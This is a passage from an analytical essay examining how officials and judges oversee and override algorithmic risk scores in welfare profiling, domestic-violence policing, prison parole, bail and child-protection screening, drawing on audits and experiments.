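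| Polish profiling | Unemployed people's job prospects | 0.58% | Ministry statistics from 2015 |
| VioGén (Spain) | Risk of repeated domestic violence | 5% | A study from 2014 |
| RisCanvi (Catalonia) | Prisoners' risk of violence, self-harm, absconding and reoffending | 1% to 5% | An official's remarks to journalists |

### Where the figures come from

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". The software combined eight facts already on file, such as age and length of unemployment, with answers that a counsellor entered during an interview. The profile determined what help someone could apply for. About a third of people fell into the lowest profile, which shut them out of most programmes, and they had no right of appeal. Counsellors could change a profile, and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry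 statistics cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how likely a man reported for domestic violence is to attack the woman again. An officer fills in a questionnaire and the software returns a risk level, which determines her protection, from occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the level by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study that found they kept the automatic result 95% of the time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the same percentage, also from research published in 2014, so the figure is old and neither report confirms the other.

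Eticas goes on to say that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score, which is a different claim. In the Polish statistics, counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. About half knew how to override the software and had been willing to, so a low override rate does not mean that most officials never disagree with a tool.

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to help decide on leave and parole. Staff assess a prisoner on 10 risk factors, or 43 in the full version, and the program returns a risk level for each of several outcomes. About 100 of the 750 people who work with it are validators, who confirm or change that level. Jordi Camps, a senior rehabilitation official, said that validators agreed with the program "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide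 whether inmates are paroled*. He told El País that professionals changed only 1% of results (Pascual, *RisCanvi*, 2021). The two statements are compatible, but a 5% override rate is five times a 1% rate, and neither figure comes from a published count.

### What a low rate can show

A low override rate fits both a good tool and a careless official. It becomes more informative if one also knows how often the tool is wrong, because officials cannot correct more errors than they make changes:

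*share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ share of results that are wrong*

Counsellors changed 58 of every 10,000 Polish profiles. If 10% of profiles were wrong, there would be 1,000 errors in every 10,000, and counsellors fixed at most 5.8% of them. If only 0.5% were wrong, there would be 50 errors, and counsellors could have fixed them all.

The second possibility is hard to believe, given how counsellors collected the answers. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. One question, about what made it difficult to find work, had 22 possible answers. These did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although applicants mentioned both repeatedly. Still, nobody can look up a person's true "employment potential", so there is no agreed standard for counting wrong profiles.

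RisCanvi is easier to assess, because prison records show what prisoners did afterwards. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, checked whether prisoners had committed violence inside prison in the six months after an assessment. The full version had rated 56% of those who did as high risk, along with 21% of those who did not. If 5% of prisoners commit such violence, roughly the overall rate that the auditors mention, then of every 1,000 prisoners:

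- 28 would be rated high risk and commit violence;
- 22 would be rated low or medium and commit violence;
- 204 would be rated high and commit none.

The rating and the outcome would disagree in 226 cases, whereas at Camps's rates validators would change between 10 and 50 ratings. That gap is too large for validators' reluctance to change ratings to be explained by the ratings being nearly always right. Validators could not have foreseen all 226 disagreements, however, and a high rating isn't a mistake just because nothing happens, since staff may have prevented the violence by watching the prisoner more closely.

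Some of the errors were avoidable. Dribia trained a newer model and found that, with the same rate of false alarms, it would identify as high risk 10 to 20 percentage points more of the prisoners who went on to offend or cause an incident. A validator reading the file might still have missed these prisoners. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people given the same 43 items predict about as well as the algorithm. They would need other information to improve on it.

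Press coverage has made RisCanvi look more reliable than it is. The tool had rated 77% of reoffenders medium or high risk, but Pascual and AlgorithmWatch both reported that 77% of the prisoners with those ratings had reoffended. AlgorithmWatch also cites a researcher who calculated from the same data that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong, which means only 18% were right. Both the 77% and the 82% can be true if only about 11% of the prisoners reoffended. A validator who had read that 77% of such warnings came true would have had good reason to trust them.

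A low override rate can also mean that a tool is working well. Camps pointed out that sex offenders often behave very well in prison, which can mislead the staff who know them, and that some staff may be harsher towards Roma prisoners or drug users. If the tool corrects such judgements, officials should not override it often. But officials can also accept a wrong score, as in the case of Lobna Hemid in Madrid. VioGén rated her low risk in 2022, and the police sent her home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes her case, but also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall. Weighing the harm against the benefit would require knowing how often officers kept a low score that was wrong and how often the software corrected an officer who would have underestimated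 the danger.

### Discretion that override rates miss

An official who distrusts a tool can also change what goes into it. Polish counsellors asked the questions aloud and chose the closest answer from a list that the unemployed person could not see. When someone gave homelessness as an obstacle to work, one counsellor recorded "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-search skills" if she thought it was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile, whatever the automatic score.

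Other officials used this freedom to help. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes clerks who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, though many of their colleagues accepted the computer's result. A clerk who selects different answers to get a different profile has in practice overruled the tool, but the system records the profile as unchanged. The figure of 0.58% therefore understates how much clerks influenced the results.

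*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites fieldwork by Brayne and Christin that found similar behaviour in an American police department and a criminal court. Staff resisted the algorithms, and where they did adopt them, their discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the work. This hidden discretion is no safer than an open override. For example, the Polish counsellor who decided in advance where a homeless person belonged left no written reason that anyone could challenge.

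In Catalonia, officials also have some discretion after the score. A prisoner with a high rating may still get leave, perhaps for a shorter time or with an electronic tag, so a validator can accept the rating while a colleague recommends release. In Poland, the lowest profile itself ruled out most of the help, so a counsellor who accepted it had little left to decide.

### Do people defer to machines?

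Experiments can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in administrative records. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to look for automation bias. Participants imagined sitting on a school board and having to end the contract of one of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95% accurate.

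The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the assessment. The table shows the share who dismissed her.

| Date | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

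None of the three studies found automation bias. Roughly nine in ten participants went against the score. The citizens treated algorithms and experts almost alike, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less.

The third study took place within weeks of the Dutch government's resignation over a childcare benefits scandal that involved a discriminatory algorithm. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked them for an example of governments using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the two kinds of score was small enough to be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal had made the others wary. That is plausible, but people who follow such news may also differ in other ways.

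Automation bias is well documented in aviation and healthcare, where people work every day with automation that is usually right. The Dutch participants used an unfamiliar algorithm once. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that long experience with a reliable tool could make participants more willing to defer to it.

Automation bias can mean ignoring evidence that contradicts the machine or failing to look for such evidence. The Dutch experiments tested only the first, because the contradictory assessment appeared next to the score in the same table. A counsellor in a Polish job centre had to find contradictory evidence herself by asking further questions in an interview of about five minutes. The experiments are good evidence that people do not blindly obey an algorithm when they can see a reason to doubt it, but they did not measure how hard people will look for one.

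Earlier experiments had similar results. In 2019 Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and found that an algorithm's prediction did not significantly change their answers. This held even when participants learned how accurate the algorithm was or had an incentive to be right. Supervision also fails when people ignore an accurate tool, although this gets less attention than deference to a bad one.

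### Advice that people already agree with

Following a tool mainly when it supports an existing belief, known as selective adherence, may be more dangerous than deferring to it generally. Green and Chen tested this in 2019 with members of the public, who predicted defendants' risk with and without an algorithm's help. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, the participants followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

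In their second Dutch study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the teacher with the low score either a typical Dutch surname or a common Moroccan one. Of the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. This is weak evidence of bias, because the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only in a test that counts differences in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.042, against 0.083 for a test in both directions). The researchers had registered that prediction in advance, which partly justifies the more lenient test.

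The study is even weaker evidence about algorithms. Among participants who believed an algorithm had produced the score, 11.6% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 10.6% dismissed the one with the Dutch name. Among those who believed human experts had produced it, the shares were 12.9% and 6.2%. Most of the overall difference therefore came from participants who thought the advice came from human experts. The contrast between the two groups could be due to chance, so the study does not show that algorithms reduce the bias, but it also does not support the researchers' expectation that algorithms would make it worse.

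The civil servants did the opposite. Of the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% the one with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to look fair, since a panel linked to the government had invited them to take part. The experiment cannot separate these explanations or show how long the effect lasted. It also does not show that officials are less prejudiced than other citizens, because the two groups answered at different times.

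In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining a recommendation did not make them trust it more.

According to Selten and colleagues, this means officers can reject faulty advice, but also that a fair system may fail to correct their prejudices. In the extreme case, an officer who followed advice only when she already agreed with it would make the same decisions she would have made alone. The tool would correct none of her mistakes, though it might make her more confident in them. She could also cite it as an official-looking reason for a decision she would otherwise have had to justify on her own.

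An officer's judgement can protect people from a tool's errors only where her own errors are different. A tool trained on arrests can overrate crime in a heavily patrolled district, and so can an officer who formed her opinion of the district on those patrols. The tool would then seem to confirm her experience, even though both reflect the same patrols.

### Can supervisors tell good advice from bad?

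The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. The experiment did not cover welfare or policing decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own prejudices still influenced them, and bias over nationality remained.

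One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to reject one foreign applicant may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants. An agency that relies on caseworkers to notice discrimination may therefore not be showing them the information they need. The professionals in the study also often put their company's interests before fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. Some might have followed a recommendation they recognised as unfair because they thought their employer would want them to.

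Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. If officials behave this way, their overrides can easily create more errors than they correct, and simply encouraging them to intervene more often could make an agency's decisions worse.

Even a tool that improves people's predictions may not improve their decisions. In another experiment cited by Lee and colleagues, Green and Chen found that risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. For instance, an official deciding whether to grant a prisoner leave may have to consider both the risk that he will reoffend and whether he can visit a dying parent. If seeing a risk level makes her think more about reoffending and less about the parent, she may refuse leave she would otherwise have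 granted, even though her estimate of the risk is now more accurate. An audit of the tool's predictions would not detect this change in how she weighs the two.

These studies do not show how experienced staff behave in their own jobs. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, tested people's predictions of recidivism when they had help from a machine learning version of RisCanvi. In an earlier version of the study (2022), participants the researchers had targeted for recruitment predicted more accurately than crowdsourced workers did on identical tasks. Results from anonymous online participants may therefore underestimate what trained supervisors can do. The professionals the researchers interviewed did not want fully automated assessments, but thought an algorithm could help with training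 and with checking difficult cases.

In the best recent field experiment, Lee and colleagues worked with an American university's admissions office in 2021–22 and built two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. The models were about equally accurate, but they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officer would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully change an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely.

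The officials in Poland and Spain, who rarely overrode their tools, had different jobs from the admissions officers. The admissions officers read essays, recommendation letters and school records, and used the score mainly to decide which applications to read first or look at again. They could reach a decision without it. The Polish software gave counsellors a completed classification, which stood unless they changed it.

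The admissions study shows that different scores did not change the decisions, but not that the decisions were right, since there is no single correct answer to who deserves a university place. Officers who take little notice of a misleading score may also take little notice of a helpful one.

### Why officials accept errors

The simplest reason officials accept a tool's errors is that they may have nothing to compare its result with. Participants in the Dutch school experiments had a written assessment that contradicted the score, and most used it. RisCanvi's validators work largely from the same risk factors as the program. A police officer using VioGén is better placed because she can talk to the woman, but this helps only if the officer has time and the woman feels able to speak openly.

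Polish counsellors had little time. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and one short-staffed office interviewed 60 to 70 a day. Changing a profile took more work than accepting it, because the counsellor had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. If typing the justification took three minutes, it would have made a 5.2-minute interview more than half as long again. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska think the requirement to justify changes partly explains why they were so rare.

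The ministry had a good reason to make profiles difficult to change. Critics of the earlier system had complained that it allowed arbitrary decisions and that the help people got depended on where they lived. A written justification lets a manager check whether a counsellor is favouring someone. But counsellors had to write one only when they changed a profile, so a counsellor who accepted a wrong profile did not have to explain the decision to anyone.

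In its training materials, the ministry also told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and his answers, and warned that people might lie to get more help. A counsellor who followed this advice would have looked for people who did not deserve their profile, and might have missed those whom the software had wrongly excluded. The people excluded had no right of appeal.

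Fear of blame could have a similar effect. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that Spanish officials accept scores from VioGén and RisCanvi to protect themselves. An official who overrules a high score takes all the blame if the man attacks again, but if she follows a low score and he attacks, people blame the protocol or the margin of error. The paper makes a legal argument and doesn't measure this effect, but it could be tested. Fear of blame should discourage officials from lowering a risk level much more than from raising it. In a system that permits both, an agency could count the changes in each direction and compare them with what happened afterwards. The 95% figure for VioGén is not enough to show whether officials behave this way.

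Rare errors make careful checking seem pointless. If a tool is wrong once in 100 cases, an official who handles 60 a day will meet about three errors every five days, on average. She may never learn that she missed them, while every correct result gives her another reason to trust the tool. Seeing a mistake can have the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues describe research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake give its forecasts less weight, even when it still does better than the human alternative. An official's trust may therefore depend more on which errors she discovers than on how many the tool makes.

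It is difficult to say which of these causes matters most. The school experiments varied the source of the advice and the teacher's name, and the admissions study varied the score. None of them varied workload, the effort of overriding or the penalty for being wrong. In the offices that produced the administrative records, all three were usually present at once, so their effects are hard to separate. For example, when Polish counsellors accepted a profile, they were short of time, had been warned that the system recorded changes, and often had little other information.

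Recent European work pays more attention to these conditions. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a 2025 report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator. In one of its examples, advisers were formally allowed to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often stopped them from doing so. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) returned to the Polish case and found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how counsellors supervised the software. She criticised earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human thinking.

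Training might have helped if counsellors accepted wrong profiles mainly because they trusted computers too much. But if the reason was that each interview lasted five minutes and each change needed a written justification, even counsellors who fully understood automation bias could have left the profile alone. After criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog, the Polish government decided to scrap profiling by December 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. It did not try longer interviews or easier overrides, so it did not test which explanation was right.

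## When judges overrule a risk score, are they right?

American judges overrule risk scores far more often than Polish counsellors changed profiles. Researchers can also estimate whether these overrides were right, because court records show what many of the defendants did next. Most of the evidence concerns bail decisions, which determine whether an arrested person may go home before trial and whether he must pay first. A bail score estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, outcomes that researchers call *pretrial misconduct*.

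### The missing outcomes

In August 2018, a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). If the judge had released him and he had missed a hearing, her mistake would have been obvious, but because he stayed in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have turned up.

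When a judge jails a defendant, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released, so researchers cannot directly check whether the detention was right. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Researchers could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, but the judge may have jailed them for something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, which would make them riskier than their scores suggest. Without any assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98% in the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

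Random assignment of cases to judges narrows that range. The city's bail judges worked rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant saw was largely a matter of chance. The judges therefore saw similar defendants on average, but some released many more than others.

In an invented example, one judge releases 80% of the defendants with low scores, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90%, and 13% of those he releases commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. A researcher can therefore estimate that 14% of all low-scoring defendants, including those the judges jailed, would commit misconduct if they were all released.

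Angelova and colleagues repeated this calculation for many different cut-offs in the score. This told them how much misconduct to expect if the city released everyone below a cut-off and jailed everyone else. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

*effect of a judge's overrides = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number*

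The comparison has to use equal release rates because a judge who frees 95% of defendants may simply accept more risk than the tool's designers did. When the rates are equal, the comparison tests whether she chose the right people to release.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Between October 2016 and March 2020, the 62 judges in the study decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rate, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better.

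Angelova and colleagues also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. This result is much less certain, with a margin of error from roughly 42% to 97%. It relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. The first figure has a standard error of one percentage point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

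The comparison with the algorithm is more secure. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed whatever most favoured the judges about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

These judges had little independent evidence with which to correct a score. They generally decided from a written report, which listed the facts behind the score and a few others, before speaking to the defendant or a lawyer. The hearing, held by video from the jail, usually lasted less than five minutes, and a prosecutor almost never attended.

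### What the better judges used

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used, such as earlier arrests.

Judges who were better at overruling the risk score differed from weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. The better group was less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a danger to others. Both facts help to predict misconduct. The weaker group was more likely to jail people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, which do little to predict misconduct.

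In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better group reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources when deciding whether to demand money for release, while the weaker group reported giving more weight to race. Court records show that the weaker judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to demand money, and the better ones were 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol. The report did not include what a defendant could afford, so a judge who guesses wrongly may set an amount that keeps a harmless poor man in jail and releases a more dangerous man who has savings.

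The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better group's rate hardly changed. Years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better one.

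### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the score. The county was testing the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge the assessment printout only for even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that only the clerk knew the next number, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

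The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of each arrest, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family and history.

This design cannot show how many people the judge asked for cash unnecessarily, because their behaviour under a signature bond is unknown. But it can show whether the score changed that number. Let *h* be the share of defendants who would commit no new crime if released on a signature. Chance makes *h* about the same in both groups. Some of these people get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, which the records show. The judge asks the rest for cash they did not need to pay:

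*unnecessary cash bail = h − share released on a signature who committed no new crime*

Subtracting one group from the other removes *h*. Of the 943 people whose cases the judge decided without the score, 494 (52.4%) were released on a signature and had no recorded new crime. With the score, it was 503 of 948 (53.1%). The score therefore seems to have reduced unnecessary cash bail by 0.7 percentage points, but in a trial of this size chance alone commonly produces differences of 2 points or more. The share of defendants who got a signature bond and then committed a new crime was 22.4% without the score and 21.3% with it, which could also be chance.

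Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of the same 1,891 cases and found no significant change in any kind of error. They also counted how often the judge and the tool agreed.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
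| Tool recommended cash, judge chose signature | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended signature, judge chose cash | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen them and about 75% when the judge had, so deference cannot explain most of the agreement.

When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear reduction in wrongful releases. On this evidence, the judge was right to overrule the tool, even though seeing its recommendations did not improve the judge's decisions.

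This comparison and the one in the mid-Atlantic city measure different things, so their results may not conflict. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, whereas the judge imposed it on 25%, and Ben-Michael and colleagues counted the extra severity against the tool. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by matching release rates. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. If the cut-off is too strict, a judge does better to be more lenient while still following the tool's ranking. The Wisconsin judge also had more independent evidence.

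The Wisconsin results are provisional. Even the journal version of the analysis (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses interim data, from about 40% of the cases enrolled.

### Frequent overrides with little gain

In *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of automation bias among judges. The scores had at most a modest effect on judges' decisions.

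Judges in the mid-Atlantic city used their discretion freely, as the court in *Loomis* wanted Wisconsin's judges to do, but most of them created more errors than they corrected.

### Judges who want something else

An override is a mistake only if the judge was trying to predict the same outcome as the tool. This distinction matters in Virginia, which began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s so that judges could divert those at low risk from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

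The score influenced sentences. Defendants who just qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges offset this leniency by sentencing people with high scores more harshly, so the total number locked up did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

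One reason judges departed from the tool was age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may understand the risk and think him less to blame. In the published version of the study (2024), Stevenson and Doleac describe the judges' departures from the tool as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

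Not every override is justified. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. Discretion let judges show mercy but also let them treat defendants unequally, and counting overrides would not distinguish between the two.

The objection has less force against the findings on bail. When setting bail, judges in the mid-Atlantic city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas a sentence can also reflect guilt and punishment. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges had other priorities anyway. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial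 fairness. The results were similar across defendants' races, ages and levels of education, and across more and less serious charges.

None of these checks covers every motive a judge might have. A judge might release a mother of small children despite a slightly higher risk, and the comparison would count any misconduct by the mother but not the benefit to her children.

### A new recommendation with the same score

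Judges may also want to avoid blame. There is evidence of this from Kentucky, which changed its recommendations without changing how it calculated the score. From March 2011, officials there scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using questions about pending cases, missed court dates and the like. Judges saw only whether the total was low (up to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high. In June, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for anyone in the low or moderate categories, but made no recommendation for the high category.

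*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares defendants just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk with those just above it, before and after the law. After the law, a score of 13 came with a recommendation for leniency, but a score of 14 did not. Judges had already treated the two categories differently, so Albright measured how much that difference grew.

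The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some had ignored before. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, and adjusted her results for this. She concluded that the recommendation by itself increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant. Albright argues that it made leniency less risky for judges, who could now share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since judges may also have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes.

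Stevenson and Doleac studied a risk assessment tool for sex offenders in Virginia. It could authorise longer sentences for people at high risk, but not shorter sentences for anyone. They found that sentences for sex offenders became shorter on average after the state introduced it. Several judges said in interviews that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency.

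A recommendation can therefore change decisions even when it does not improve anyone's predictions. Removing one can also make decisions less lenient. Albright cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement by Hausman (2024), who found that release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its software. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

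### Arrests, and a handful of American tools

Arrests depend partly on where police patrol, so using them to evaluate a judge's decision can make a correct decision look wrong. If she frees a man from a heavily policed district who is no more dangerous than anyone else, the police may arrest him for something they would have missed elsewhere. An algorithm trained on arrest records has an advantage over the judge when both are evaluated by arrests, because it learned to predict that same flawed measure.

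Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies of missed court dates more, because missed court dates depend less on policing than arrests do. On that measure, Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern as in their main results, and the Wisconsin trial again found no significant benefit from showing judges the score. Flaws in arrest data are thus unlikely to explain either result, though they could still affect the estimated size of the difference.

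It is unclear how far the findings apply elsewhere, because they come from a few tools in a few American courts, and Angelova and colleagues studied a single city. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Rambachan (2024) analyzed another set of bail decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so it does not contradict the 90%, but it is a much weaker claim. They also cite a review of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending where officials used risk scores, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

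The results are an especially uncertain guide to benefit checks, because officials there can often verify a fact, as HMRC's staff did with payroll records, rather than predict what someone will do.

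## Can child protection workers correct a risk score?

Much of the best evidence for supervised tools comes from child protection. American agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, and they cannot visit every family. Staff have minutes to decide which calls to investigate, using the caller's account and whatever the agency already knows. If they miss a serious case, a child may stay in danger, but an investigation can frighten and humiliate parents who did nothing wrong.

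Some agencies now give child protection workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child in foster care within two years. In a version used in Colorado, a score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%. The score comes mainly from the family's past contact with child protection, and it does not use race or the new allegation. If the model scores two randomly chosen children, one whom the authorities later placed in foster care and one whom they did not, it gives the first child the higher score about 76% of the time.

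### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, tested whether this score helped workers in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers met there each weekday morning. They heard each caller's account read aloud, looked up the family's records and talked until they agreed on whether to send an investigator. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the tool showed the score for some families, chosen at random, and not for the rest. A family stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

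Teams could ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Grimon and Mills counted each child's hospital visits starting 30 days after the report. The table shows six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

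| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children, without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (such as emergencies) | 543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 79 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 15 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 12 | −16% | 0.585 |

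All six measures fell, but none of the falls meets the usual standard for statistical significance (p below 0.05). An earlier version of the paper reportedly put the fall in injuries at 29%. An index combining the six fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures before the trial but not the index, and a simpler count of harm-related visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.100). The clearest improvement was among the children with the most visits. The share of children in the worst 1% on the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, or roughly 20 fewer children, though they had not registered that test either.

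The trial therefore gives good but not overwhelming evidence that the score protected children. Its main advantage over most studies of risk scores is its use of hospital records, which the agency does not control. The trial found no clear effect on new hotline reports or removals, but it was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

### How the score helped

Teams investigated about 30% of the children whether or not they had access to the score, and access did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. With access, they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores.

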